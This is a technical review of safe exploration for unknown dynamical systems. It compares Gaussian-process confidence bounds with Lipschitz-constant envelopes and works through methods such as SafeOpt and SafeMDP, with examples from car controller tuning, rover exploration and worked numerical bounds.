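# Gaussian-process confidence bounds and Lipschitz bounds for safe exploration of unknown dynamical systems

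## Exploring an unknown system without entering unsafe states

Safe exploration is the problem of learning about an unknown system through experiments, none of which may go badly wrong. It comes up when a robot arm learns to reach past an obstacle, when doctors adjust a brain stimulator to a patient, and when engineers tune the steering of a moving car. The learner must judge whether each trial is safe before running it, using only its starting assumptions and earlier noisy measurements. Two kinds of error bounds can be used to make this judgment. One kind uses Gaussian processes, which are statistical models of unknown functions, to give intervals that contain the true value with high probability. The other uses a Lipschitz constant, a known limit on how steeply the unknown function can rise or fall, to give bounds that are certain to hold if that limit and a limit on the measurement error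 are both correct.

### A car tuned lap by lap

*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025) describes tuning the steering controller of an Opel Astra that steers itself along a planned path on a test track, at about 55 km/h on the straights. The controller has three numerical settings. A computer scores each lap and proposes new settings. Bad settings can let the car drift off the track, while others hold the path closely through the corners but then make the car oscillate on the straight.

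Menn and colleagues defined a safety function for each danger. The first is 2 metres minus the car's largest sideways distance from the path. The second is 0.2 radians per second minus the car's fastest rotation after they injected a virtual sideways error of 1 metre on the longest straight, to imitate a gust of wind. Settings are safe if both values are at least zero. Nobody can write these functions down beforehand, and the only way to find their values for particular settings is to drive the car with those settings.

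The team started from settings they knew to be safe. In 15 trials with one setting free to vary, the car broke neither limit and its tracking score improved by about 70% over the starting point. In 13 more trials with all three settings free, it again broke neither limit and improved by about 28% over the starting point for those trials. These are too few trials to test a safety guarantee rigorously, and a rival method based on Gaussian processes also had no violations in simulations of the same task.

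### What is unknown: the safety function or the dynamics

Underneath each lap is a dynamical system. It has a state x(t), such as position, heading and speed, and an input u(t), such as a steering command, and it moves by the rule

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) + noise.

Tuning a controller does not require knowing this rule. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, describe fixing the controller's settings, running the system for one episode, and scoring the trajectory. The score is then an unknown function of the settings alone, and each episode gives one noisy measurement of it.

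The problem comes in two versions, and f stands for the function the learner has to bound in each. In the version with an unknown safety function, f(x) is the safety value of a setting or state x. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard form. At trial t the learner picks an input x_t and receives a measurement y_t = f(x_t) + ε_t, where ε_t is noise. Every input it picks must satisfy f(x_t) ≥ h, where h is the safety threshold (zero for the car). The learner starts from an initial safe set S₀, a non-empty set of inputs already known to satisfy this constraint.

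When the dynamics are unknown, f is the rule of motion, and the constraints are usually known. For example, a drone may have a map of every obstacle but no accurate model of how the air will push it. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) studies this case in simulated drone flight and car racing. A bound on one number is no longer enough to determine whether a trial is safe, because the learner has to predict a path. Each step starts from the uncertain result of the previous one, so errors can build up.

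In both versions the requirement applies to every trial, including the first. Fiedler and colleagues stress that the safety mechanism therefore cannot be adjusted during a practice phase. When a crash only wastes a run, they instead recommend methods that allow a few crashes in exchange for bolder exploration.

The initial safe set S₀ can be modest. For a robot arm, *A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm* (Baumann, Kowalczyk et al., 2023) suggests settings that barely move it. For a car on a highway, *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp et al., 2018) suggests a simple backup controller that holds the car near the middle of its lane at low speed. The choice of S₀ also affects later exploration, because a cautious learner grows its safe set outward from S₀ and may never find a second safe region on the far side of an unsafe one.

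### The loop that the methods share

Nearly all the methods repeat the same cycle:

1. Bound f. From the data so far, compute a lower and an upper bound on f at every input.
2. Certify a safe set, made up of the inputs for which the lower bound guarantees a value of at least h.
3. Choose a trial inside that set.
4. Measure, add the result to the data, and go back to step 1.

The third step leaves the most freedom. SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, started this line of work. It considers safe inputs that might be the best, as well as "expanders", safe inputs where a favourable reading would let the learner certify more inputs as safe. It picks the one with the widest gap between the bounds. Many variants also keep the tightest bounds found so far at each input, so that the safe set never shrinks.

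Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, use the lower bound to build a pessimistic set of states the learner may visit, and the upper bound to build an optimistic set of all states that might still prove safe. Exploration adds states from the optimistic set to the pessimistic set. The learner stops considering states outside the optimistic set because they are almost certainly unsafe.

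Gaussian-process and Lipschitz methods differ mainly in step 1, but the rest of the loop depends on the result of that step. If the lower bound is too high, the learner runs an unsafe trial. A bound is conservative if it is valid but far too low, in which case the learner rules out safe actions and may never leave S₀. A guarantee is fragile if it fails as soon as one of its assumptions is slightly wrong.

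### Getting there and getting back

As Murali and colleagues note, a learner that moves through states benefits from a safe state only if it can both reach it and leave it safely. A Mars rover, for example, must drive to each new location and later drive away, whereas an engineer tuning a car can enter any settings, regardless of those used on the last lap.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) formalizes safe exploration for a world with finitely many states and known, deterministic moves. A state is reachable if one action leads to it from the current safe set. It is returnable if some sequence of actions leads from it back to that set, passing only through states already certified as safe. The learner may enter a new state only if the state is certified safe, reachable and returnable.

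In a 2016 simulation, a rover explored a 120 by 70 metre patch of real Martian terrain with a crater in one corner that it could enter but not leave. The rover soon got stuck when it checked only for safety, and it drove over the crater's edge when it checked only that it could get back. With both checks, it explored over 80% of the safely reachable area within 525 iterations and stayed out of the crater. Murali and colleagues enforced both requirements in a 2026 simulation on another patch of Mars, where a sixth of the cells were unsafe. Their method, which replaces the Gaussian process with an estimator that needs less computation, had no violations, compared with one for the Gaussian-process method they tested it against.

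Some systems cannot be explored this way. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) extends the two requirements to continuous motion and gives the example of a pendulum that can swing in only one direction. The pendulum has to come close to an obstacle to learn about it, and by then it can no longer turn back. The paper's theorem on full exploration therefore assumes that the system can steer right up to the edge of its certified region, which holds for many cars, wheeled robots and drones.

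When the dynamics are unknown, the controller can only predict whether the system will be able to return to safety. Koller and colleagues let the system leave its safe region only while the controller has a return trajectory that will work with high probability despite model errors. Prajapat and colleagues (2025) similarly require each plan to respect the constraints and end in the safe set under every model of the dynamics consistent with the data. The system must remain able to return, but it doesn't have to do so each time. How far it can safely go depends on how good the model is, and how good the model can become depends on where the system can go to collect data. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) studies this circular dependency.

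### Why data alone certify nothing

Without assumptions about f, a learner cannot tell from its measurements whether an untested input is safe. Suppose it has measured f without noise at a hundred inputs and found every value above h. A function g that equals f everywhere except at an untested input x*, where g lies below h, would give the same measurements.

The functions f and g produce exactly the same data, so no rule that uses only the data can certify x*.

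Requiring f to be continuous does not help, because however densely the learner has sampled, a continuous function can still drop sharply and recover between x* and the nearest measurement. The learner needs a numerical bound on how fast or how wildly f can vary. If measurements are noisy, a reading slightly above h does not prove that even the tested input is safe unless the reading's error is also bounded. Turchetta and colleagues accordingly call safe exploration impossible without prior knowledge, and Koller and colleagues say reliable error estimates are impossible for arbitrary functions.

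*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) counts Gaussian-process models and Lipschitz continuity among the restrictive assumptions behind most provable methods for unknown dynamics. Its alternative builds on conformal prediction, which uses a model's errors on earlier data to set the width of an error band. However, standard conformal prediction assumes that new data resemble the old, and exploring untried states tends to violate this assumption.

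### Limits on the function and limits on the noise

The Lipschitz constant L is a limit on slope. For any two inputs x and x′,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′).

In their first experiment on the real car, Menn and colleagues used a Lipschitz constant of L = 4 for the sideways-distance function, with the setting rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Under this bound, moving the setting by a tenth of its range can change the largest sideways error by at most 0.4 metres. The data, L and a noise bound confine f between an upper and a lower surface, called the Lipschitz envelope.

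A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. Updating it with data gives a mean (the best guess) and a standard deviation (the remaining uncertainty) at every input. The kernel k(x, x′) specifies how strongly the values at two inputs are related, and its length scale sets how fast that relation fades with distance. The longer the length scale, the farther away a measurement is informative. The GP interval extends β standard deviations on each side of the mean, where β is a chosen confidence multiplier.

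To prove that such an interval contains f, one needs a limit on f as well. Each kernel defines a family of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which consists of weighted sums of kernel functions, f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), and the limits of such sums. The size of a function in this space is its RKHS norm, where

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ),

and the usual assumption is that ‖f‖ ≤ B for a known number B.

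The norm bound B limits how sharply f can change between inputs that the kernel treats as close. Suppose k(x, x) = 1 and two inputs have kernel value ρ. Any function equal to +1 at one input and −1 at the other then has a norm of at least √(2/(1 − ρ)), which is 2 when ρ = 0.5 and 10 when ρ = 0.98. For common smooth kernels, a norm bound also implies that f has some Lipschitz constant. But B has meaning only for a specific kernel and length scale, whereas L depends only on f and the choice of distance measure.

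The noise must also be limited. A noise bound E is the largest error any single measurement can have. The error need not be random. For example, a sensor may always read slightly high, as long as the offset stays within E. Sub-Gaussian noise is random, and its large values are at least as rare as those of a normal distribution with scale R. Formally, for noise ε, the expected value of exp(sε) is at most exp(s²R²/2) for every real number s. This condition covers normally distributed noise, which has no largest value, and zero-mean noise between −R and R. Prajapat and colleagues (2025) assume that the noise is both bounded and sub-Gaussian.

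### "With probability 1 − δ" and "always"

A GP guarantee usually means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, f lies between its bounds at every input and after every trial. Fiedler and colleagues point out that the probability is over the data, not f, which is fixed. If the same car went through the same tuning many times, with fresh measurement noise each time, a bound would fail at some input or after some trial in at most a fraction δ of the runs.

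Guaranteeing safety across a whole run requires wider confidence intervals than guaranteeing it in each trial separately. If each of 100 independent trials were safe with probability 95%, the whole run would be safe with a probability of only about 0.6%. In their 2016 rover simulation, Turchetta and colleagues avoided the wider intervals by fixing the multiplier at 2, which aims for safety in each iteration rather than across all of them.

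Menn and colleagues prove that if L and E are correct for each safety function and the starting settings are safe, then every trial in every run is safe, with no failure probability δ. This guarantee is still conditional, because it does not account for the chance that L or E is too small. GP guarantees are conditional too, since their δ covers only unlucky noise and not the chance that the kernel is wrong or B is too small.

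The certainty depends on the noise bound E as well as the Lipschitz constant L. Murali and colleagues assume a known L but allow sub-Gaussian noise, so their guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ. Sub-Gaussian noise includes normally distributed errors, which no finite E can bound, so even knowing the slope of f exactly would not rule out a misleading run of measurements.

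## The case for Gaussian-process confidence bounds

Short formulas give the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian process (GP), but it is harder to determine how many standard deviations an interval must span before a learner can rely on it for safety. That number depends on whether f is a fixed function or a random draw from the prior, the GP's distribution over functions before any data arrive.

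### The mean and standard deviation after t trials

Suppose the learner has measured f at inputs x₁, …, x_t and obtained readings y₁, …, y_t. If the prior mean is zero, the updated (posterior) mean and variance at any input x are

μ_t(x) = k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ y

σ_t²(x) = k(x, x) − k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ k_t(x).

Here y is the column of readings, and k_t(x) is the column of kernel values between x and each measured input, which express how much each reading bears on x. The matrix K_t holds the kernel values between the measured inputs. Including it in the inverse keeps a cluster of near-identical trials from counting as many separate pieces of evidence. The number λ is the noise variance the model assumes, and I is the identity matrix. Without λ, the mean would pass exactly through every reading.

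The mean is therefore a weighted sum of the readings. The variance is its prior value k(x, x) minus the amount that the data explain. With a kernel variance of 1 and λ = 0.01, one reading lowers the standard deviation at the measured input from 1 to about 0.1. The standard deviation falls only to 0.87 at an input whose kernel value with the measured input is 0.5, and it stays at 1 far away.

The variance formula does not include the readings y, so for a given kernel and λ, a learner can calculate before a trial how much that trial will reduce its uncertainty.

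### From one input to every input and every trial

GP intervals commonly extend two standard deviations on each side of the mean. If f is a random draw from the prior and the noise is normal, this "two sigma" band contains f about 95% of the time at any one input chosen in advance.

A safe learner needs more than that. It checks the lower bound at every candidate input and picks a trial partly because the bound looks favourable there, which is just where an error is most dangerous. It then does the same after every new reading. In symbols, the guarantee it needs is

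P( |f(x) − μ_t(x)| ≤ β σ_t(x) for all x and all t ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, worked out what this costs in the simplest case, where f is a random draw from the prior and there are only N possible inputs. A normal variable lies more than c standard deviations from its mean with probability at most exp(−c²/2), so the chance of a miss at any of N inputs is at most N·exp(−c²/2). To cover every trial as well, they allot a failure probability of 6δ/(π²t²) to trial t, because these amounts add up to δ over an endless run. Solving for c gives

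β_t = √(2 ln(N π² t² / (6δ))).

For a thousand inputs and δ = 0.01, β is 4.9 at the first trial and 6.5 at the hundredth. The interval therefore has to be two or three times as wide as the two-sigma band to cover all thousand inputs at once. This widening is modest, and it stays modest as N and t grow because β depends on them only through a logarithm.

This argument fails when the inputs form a continuum, since N is then infinite. It also doesn't apply to a fixed f that was not drawn from a distribution. There are two ways to repair it, each with different assumptions.

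### A fixed function with a bounded norm

One fix is to treat f as a fixed function whose RKHS norm is at most B, so that only the noise is random. The GP then serves as a computational tool. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, describe its prior and noise model as only an aid to designing the algorithm.

The error f(x) − μ_t(x) then has two parts. The first would remain even if every reading were noiseless, because the model smooths the data and the data do not cover every input. This part is at most σ_t(x) for a function of norm 1, so it is at most B·σ_t(x) for a function of norm B. The second part is a weighted sum of the measurement errors. It is hard to bound because the learner chose later inputs based on earlier readings, which contain those errors, so the weights depend on the noise.

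The proofs handle this with a "self-normalized" inequality, which compares the accumulated noise with the amount of data collected. They construct a non-negative quantity that starts at 1 and whose expected value never rises, like the fortune of a gambler whose game is never favourable. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this quantity ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, so the resulting error bound holds for all trials at once with probability at least 1 − δ. It also holds for all inputs at once, because the inequality limits the size of the error as a single object in the function space, and the error at any x is at most that size times σ_t(x)/√λ.

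Srinivas and colleagues gave the first multiplier of this kind. Written with B as a bound on the norm itself, it is

β_t = √(2B² + 300 γ_t ln³(t/δ)),

and it requires noise with a known largest value. The quantity γ_t is the maximum information gain. For a particular set of inputs, the information gain is

½ ln det(I + K/λ),

which measures how much readings at those inputs reduce the uncertainty about f. The maximum γ_t is the largest value that any t inputs could give. One reading in the example above yields ½ ln 101, or about 2.3, and a second reading right next to it adds little.

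How fast γ_t grows depends on the kernel. The squared exponential kernel, exp(−distance²/2l²) with length scale l, describes very smooth functions. Srinivas and colleagues proved that for this kernel γ_t grows no faster than (ln t)^(d+1) in d dimensions. Matérn kernels describe rougher functions, and a parameter ν controls their smoothness. For these kernels, Srinivas and colleagues' bound is a power of t with exponent d(d+1)/(2ν + d(d+1)). Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023), in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, use a later result that lowers the exponent to d/(2ν + d), apart from logarithmic factors. With ν = 5/2 and d = 2, the exponent drops from 0.55 to 0.29.

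Chowdhury and Gopalan removed the factor of 300 and the cubed logarithm, and allowed sub-Gaussian noise:

β_t = B + R√(2(γ_{t−1} + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

Here R is the noise scale. To compute a numerical bound, an engineer still has to find γ, and its known growth rates omit the constants.

Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, got around this by noting that a controller needs the bound only after the data are in. It can use the determinant for the inputs it actually measured and ignore the worst case over all possible inputs. A slightly sharper version of the same idea turned out to follow from Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's earlier doctoral thesis, which most researchers on kernel methods had overlooked. Whitehouse and colleagues later gave it a simpler proof. In the present notation it is

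β = B + (R/√λ) · √(ln det(I + K_t/λ) − 2 ln δ).

Fiedler and colleagues (2024) print this formula without the theorem's square root over the determinant. This omission doubles the ln det term, but the calculation just below the formula in their paper uses the correct form.

### One number worked out

With one observation, a kernel variance of 1, λ = 0.01, R = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and B = 10, we get R/√λ = 1, ln det(I + K/λ) = ln 101 = 4.62 and −2 ln δ = 9.21. The square root of 4.62 + 9.21 is 3.72. Multiplying this by R/√λ and adding B gives a β of about 13.7.

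The interval's width depends on both the multiplier β and σ, and λ affects both. The theorem allows any positive λ, whatever the true noise variance, but Chowdhury and Gopalan's bound uses a value slightly above 1, which makes β smaller and σ much larger. The table compares the intervals at the one measured input, for noise that never exceeds 0.1.

| Multiplier | λ | β | Interval at the measured input |
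|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivas and colleagues | 0.01 | about 320 | ±32 |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan | just above 1 | 10.3 | ±7.3 |
| Computable form | 0.01 | 13.7 | ±1.4 |
| Fixed at 2, without proof | 0.01 | 2 | ±0.2 |

A norm of at most 10 implies that f lies between −10 and 10 everywhere, so the oldest bound adds nothing here. The computable form narrows the range considerably, but ±1.4 is still wide compared with a measurement error of at most 0.1, and most of that width comes from B.

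Practitioners have usually avoided the problem by picking a smaller β. In 2009 simulations without a safety constraint, Srinivas and colleagues found that their algorithm did better with the squared multiplier divided by five. Fiedler and colleagues (2024) list later safe-learning implementations that fixed β at 2, 3 or 4, and say they know of no earlier SafeOpt implementation that used a proven value.

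In the worked example, with R² = λ and δ = 0.01, the noise term is at least 3.03 before any data arrive, so the theorem cannot justify β = 2 for any B. After one reading, it justifies β = 4 only if B is at most 0.28. A function with a norm that small never exceeds 0.28, although the model's prior has a standard deviation of 1.

Fiedler and colleagues (2021) object that nobody has a principled way to derive a constant β from facts about a real system, whereas B, R and δ each have a clear meaning. They concede that a good value of B can be hard to find. Small constants often work, but in simulations they have also led to unsafe trials.

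Better proofs of this type would probably not gain much more. Whitehouse and colleagues cite a result by Tor Lattimore showing that the noise term's dependence on information gain cannot improve in general. *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* (2025) instead relaxes the noise assumption, deriving confidence widths that GP methods can use when the noise is not sub-Gaussian.

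### A random draw from the prior

The alternative is to assume that f is a random draw from the GP prior. Srinivas and colleagues point out that such a draw has an infinite RKHS norm with probability one, so it violates the norm assumption for every finite B. Draws are rougher than the functions in the RKHS. With a squared exponential kernel, the RKHS contains only analytic functions, which are so smooth that their values on any small interval determine them everywhere, while draws can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function.

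Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, proved a bound for this case that needs neither B nor the information gain. They lay a grid over the input set so that every input is within a distance τ of a grid point. The union argument for finitely many inputs then covers the grid, and continuity covers the gaps. If M(τ) is the number of grid points, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every x,

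|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β(τ) σ(x) + r(τ),

where

β(τ) = √(2 ln(M(τ)/δ)) and r(τ) = (L_μ + L)τ + β(τ) ω(τ).

L and L_μ are the Lipschitz constants of f and the posterior mean, and ω(τ) bounds how much σ can change over a distance τ.

This GP bound does use a Lipschitz constant, but only to cover the gaps between grid points, which the user can make as small as desired. On a unit square with δ = 0.01, a spacing of τ = 0.001 takes about a million grid points and gives β = 6.1. A spacing a thousand times finer takes a trillion points, but β rises only to 8.0. Nobody has to visit these points, because the formula uses only their number. With L = 4, the value for the car's sideways distance, the finer spacing reduces the term Lτ from 0.004 to 0.000004. Overestimating L tenfold would then hardly matter, whereas in a Lipschitz envelope it would shrink the distance over which a reading can certify nearby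 points to a tenth.

The other gap terms, L_μ and ω(τ), may require a finer grid than L alone would, because L_μ can grow with the amount of data and ω(τ) shrinks only with the square root of τ. The theorem covers only a single data set, so a learner that updates its bounds after every trial has to divide δ among the trials, as Srinivas and colleagues do.

If L is unknown, Lederer and colleagues use the prior to derive a value for L that holds with a chosen probability. This requires no further knowledge about f, but it makes the bound depend even more on the kernel being right.

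The guarantee also has a different meaning. If the prior describes a population of cars, the interval fails for at most a fraction δ of combinations of car and noise sequence, but it could fail most of the time for one unusual car. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2023), in *Episodic Gaussian Process-Based Learning Control with Vanishing Tracking Errors*, acknowledge that an f with low prior density can lie outside an interval with high prior probability. They consider the assumption mild in practice, since users can tune the kernel or recalibrate the model. However, tuning requires data, and a safe learner has little at the start.

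Researchers are still narrowing GP intervals. *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (2025) reports intervals that contained more than 99% of test points and were narrower than those of rival methods. Those tests used ordinary regression data, where an algorithm does not use the bound to choose its next input.

### SafeOpt step by step

SafeOpt uses a valid confidence interval to choose trials. In its original version, the function f is both the score to maximize and the safety function.

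1. **Tighten the bounds.** The algorithm intersects the newest GP interval at each input with all earlier ones. If every interval contains f, so does their intersection. Call its ends ℓ_t(x) and u_t(x). For inputs in S₀, the lower end starts at h.
2. **Extend the safe set.** A new input x′ becomes safe if some input x that was already safe satisfies ℓ_t(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, where d is distance.
3. **Find the expanders.** A safe input x is an expander if u_t(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ outside the safe set.
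4. **Find the maximizers.** A safe input is a possible maximizer if its upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the safe set. Any other input is certainly worse than one the learner already has.
5. **Run the trial.** Among the expanders and maximizers, the algorithm tests the input with the largest gap u_t(x) − ℓ_t(x).

Suppose h = 0 and L = 4, and the interval at a safe setting runs from 0.8 to 1.2. The lower end certifies every setting within 0.8/4 = 0.2 of it. The upper end would certify settings within 1.2/4 = 0.3, so the safe setting is an expander if an uncertified setting lies between 0.2 and 0.3 away.

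In this version, the GP bounds f at inputs that are already safe, and only the Lipschitz constant extends those bounds to new inputs. An error in either B or L can therefore lead to an unsafe trial. Step 2 does not use the GP's predictions at uncertified inputs, even when they are quite precise.

In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) dropped the Lipschitz constant L, which they regarded as one more parameter to tune. Their safe set contains every setting whose GP lower bound is at least the safety threshold h. To check whether a safe setting is an expander, they refit the GP as if a noise-free trial there had returned its upper bound. The setting is an expander if this would add any new setting to the safe set.

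In 2015 they used this variant with β = 2 to tune a real quadrotor, and had no failures during the experiments. Stenger and colleagues credit the work with introducing safe Bayesian optimization to control and robotics, and the variant became especially popular among roboticists. It doesn't need the Lipschitz constant L, but its safety then depends entirely on the kernel and β. Fiedler and colleagues (2024) keep L in their own algorithms because, they argue, a learner that knows a Lipschitz bound should use it.

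### What the Gaussian process offers in return

Supporters of GP bounds accept these demanding assumptions because the model uses each reading unusually well, partly by averaging out noise. In the worked example, a single reading gives an interval of ±1.4 at the measured input. After 100 readings there, σ is a tenth as large and β has risen only to 14.3, so the interval is ±0.14. If we assume only that no error exceeds E in size, we cannot guarantee this improvement, since all 100 errors might be equal. But averaging helps only if the errors have mean zero, so it cannot remove a sensor's constant offset.

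The GP also combines readings from several places, whereas a Lipschitz lower bound at each input comes from the single reading that gives the highest bound there. With a squared exponential kernel of length scale 1 and the same constants as before, a reading at 0 gives an interval of ±6.6 at the input 0.5. A second reading at 1, equally far away, narrows the interval to ±2.7, and two more at −1 and 2 narrow it to ±2.0. If the readings at 0 and 1 were equal, the second would not raise the Lipschitz lower bound at 0.5.

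The shape of the data matters as well as the amount. Suppose the readings at −1, 0, 1 and 2 are 3, 2, 2 and 3. The GP mean at 0.5 is about 1.7, lower than any of the readings, because the readings fall towards the gap from both sides. This low mean is a useful warning of a dip, but it is only as reliable as the kernel, and with B = 10 the confidence interval still extends below zero.

A learner can also use σ to choose where to measure next. Srinivas and colleagues show that always measuring at the most uncertain input collects at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the information that the best possible set of inputs would give. A safe learner cannot measure at every input, so SafeOpt follows the same principle only within its safe set.

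These properties let researchers prove that a cautious learner will eventually explore everything it can safely reach. SafeOpt provably finds the best safely reachable input with high probability. Turchetta and colleagues proved a similar result for a learner that has to travel between states. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, applies the Lipschitz test from SafeOpt and then keeps only the states it can safely reach and return from. It takes the shortest safe path to the most uncertain expander, measures there, and repeats.

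To state the theorem, let R₀ be the set of states that a learner could certify, reach and return from if it eventually measured every safe state perfectly, and let R_ε be the smaller set it could obtain with measurements accurate to within ε. Assume that the safety function has a known Lipschitz constant L and a norm of at most B, that the noise has mean zero and a known largest value, and that the learner can travel safely between any two states in S₀. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeMDP never visits an unsafe state, and after finitely many measurements its certified set contains all of R_ε and nothing outside R₀. The number of measurements is at most the smallest t for which

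t / (β_t² γ_t) ≥ C · |R₀| / ε²,

where |R₀| is the number of states in R₀, C = 8/ln(1 + 1/λ), and β_t is the multiplier of Srinivas and colleagues.

In the proof, each measurement at a state whose confidence interval is still wider than ε yields information of at least order ε²/β_t², and the total information cannot exceed γ_t. If β_t² γ_t grows more slowly than t, the learner eventually has no expanders with intervals wider than ε. Then either the safe set grows or no states remain to be added, and the set can grow at most |R₀| times.

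The theorem assumes that the learner knows exactly where each action leads. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends the scheme to environments where actions have partly random outcomes. Its method keeps a pessimistic and an optimistic safe set, and adds a state to either set only if the learner can reach it and return without leaving that set.

SafeMDP's bound is useless for predicting how long exploration takes. For 1,000 reachable states, ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, it exceeds 10¹⁴ measurements even if γ_t never rises above 10. The 2016 rover simulation took only 525 iterations, but it used a fixed multiplier that the theorem does not cover.

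## The case for bounds from a known Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz bound has no multiplier β to choose. It follows by simple arithmetic from a measurement, the noise bound E and the Lipschitz constant L, and it holds with certainty if E and L are correct.

### From one reading to an envelope

Suppose the learner tries an input x′ and reads y. The error is at most E in either direction, so f(x′) lies between y − E and y + E. Moving from x′ to another input x changes f by at most L·d(x, x′). Putting the two together gives

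y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≤ f(x) ≤ y + E + L·d(x, x′).

With two input settings, the lower bound is a cone. Its tip is at height y − E above x′, and its sides descend at slope L in every direction. The upper bound is the same cone turned upside down, with its tip at y + E. The surface of f must lie between them.

The learner can certify every input where the lower cone is at least h. These inputs form a ball around x′ with radius (y − E − h)/L. For y = 1.2, E = 0.2, L = 2 and h = 0, the radius is (1.2 − 0.2)/2 = 0.5. Doubling L to 4 halves the radius to 0.25.

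Each further reading adds its own pair of cones, and f has to respect all of them. The Lipschitz envelope is therefore

ℓ(x) = maxᵢ ( yᵢ − E − L·d(x, xᵢ) )

u(x) = minᵢ ( yᵢ + E + L·d(x, xᵢ) ).

A neighbouring reading can narrow the bounds even at an input the learner has already measured. In the example, the first reading puts f(x′) between 1.0 and 1.4. If a second reading 0.05 away gives 0.9, then f(x′) can be at most 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.2. But if the second reading gives 0.6, the upper bound falls to 0.9, below the lower bound of 1.0. No function fits both readings under the assumed L and E, so at least one of these constants must be too small. Readings that are consistent so far don't prove the constants right, because a later reading may contradict them.

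### Older uses of the same cones

Mathematicians used these cones long before anyone used them for safety. Lipschitz optimization uses them to find the highest point of a function with a known slope limit. The search can skip any region where the upper envelope lies below the best value found so far. As Fiedler and colleagues note, this literature usually assumes noise-free measurements. In *Lipschitz Optimisation for Lipschitz Interpolation* (2017), Calliess traces the use of the cones for prediction back at least to the era of "Russian mathematics" and lists three later names for it: Lipschitz interpolation, nonlinear set membership and kinky inference.

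The set membership version came from control engineering. In *Set Membership identification of nonlinear systems*, Milanese and Novara (2004) wanted to learn a system's dynamics from a record of its inputs and outputs without the usual step of choosing a form for f, such as a polynomial or a neural network, and fitting it to the data. The chosen form is usually only approximately right, and the resulting error is hard to estimate. They assumed only a limit on the gradient of f and a limit on each measurement error, and kept every function consistent with both limits and the data. The envelope marks the highest and lowest values these functions take at each input.

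The method was tried in 2004 on a water heater, a mechanical system with input saturation and a vehicle with controlled suspension. The heater data were 3,000 samples of voltage and water temperature, recorded every three seconds. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (Huang, Roberts and Calliess, 2023) reports that engineers have since built several predictive controllers for safety-critical systems on bounds of this kind.

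In *Conservative decision-making and inference in uncertain dynamical systems*, Calliess (2014) named a more general version "kinky inference", after the kinks where one cone takes over from another. It can also use other knowledge about f. If f cannot be negative, the lower surface never goes below zero. If a robot's position is known only to within 0.01 and L = 2, the error limit on each reading grows by 0.02. The distance measure can also reflect what is known about f. If f repeats with every turn of a wheel, the measure can treat the same angle on different turns as the same input, so that one reading applies to every turn.

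### The tightest bounds on these premises

Milanese and Novara proved that no narrower bounds are valid if the learner knows only L, E and the data. The reason is that the lower surface ℓ could itself be f. It never falls or rises faster than L, because it is the maximum of cones that don't. It also passes within E of every reading, provided the readings are consistent with one another. Anyone who claims a higher lower bound at some input is therefore ruling out a function that meets every premise. (Milanese and Novara require f to be differentiable, which ℓ is not at its kinks, but differentiable functions can come as close to it as desired.)

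If an input x is outside the initial safe set and ℓ(x) is below h, then x is unsafe under some function consistent with the learner's data and assumptions. A method that still certifies x as safe must assume more about f or the noise, or accept some risk.

The midpoint between the two surfaces has the smallest worst-case error of any single estimate of f, equal to half the width of the envelope. The midpoint is useful when a controller needs one prediction as well as a range.

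Even the tightest envelope can be very wide. Its surfaces have a slope of exactly L almost everywhere, so the learner has to allow for a function that falls at the maximum rate in every direction from every reading, which few real functions do. If f is steep in one region and nearly flat elsewhere, a single L makes the learner treat the flat part as if it were steep too.

Milanese and Novara offer two partial remedies. The first subtracts an approximate model from f and applies the cones to the remainder. If the model captures most of a steep trend and the remainder has a slope of at most 0.5, the bounds widen at 0.5 per unit of distance, however steep f itself is. The second rescales the inputs when f changes much faster with one input than with another. With either remedy, the learner must trust a new slope limit, for the remainder or for each input separately.

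### What repeated readings can do

Repeated readings don't necessarily help just because the errors are limited. But if the errors are random, the envelope can narrow quickly, because it keeps the tightest bounds from the readings instead of averaging them. Suppose the errors are independent and spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, with E = 0.1. After 100 readings at one input, the highest error is probably close to 0.1 and the lowest close to −0.1, so the highest reading minus E and the lowest reading plus E nearly meet. The interval between them is about 0.004 wide on average, compared with 0.28 for the GP interval in the earlier worked example after as many readings.

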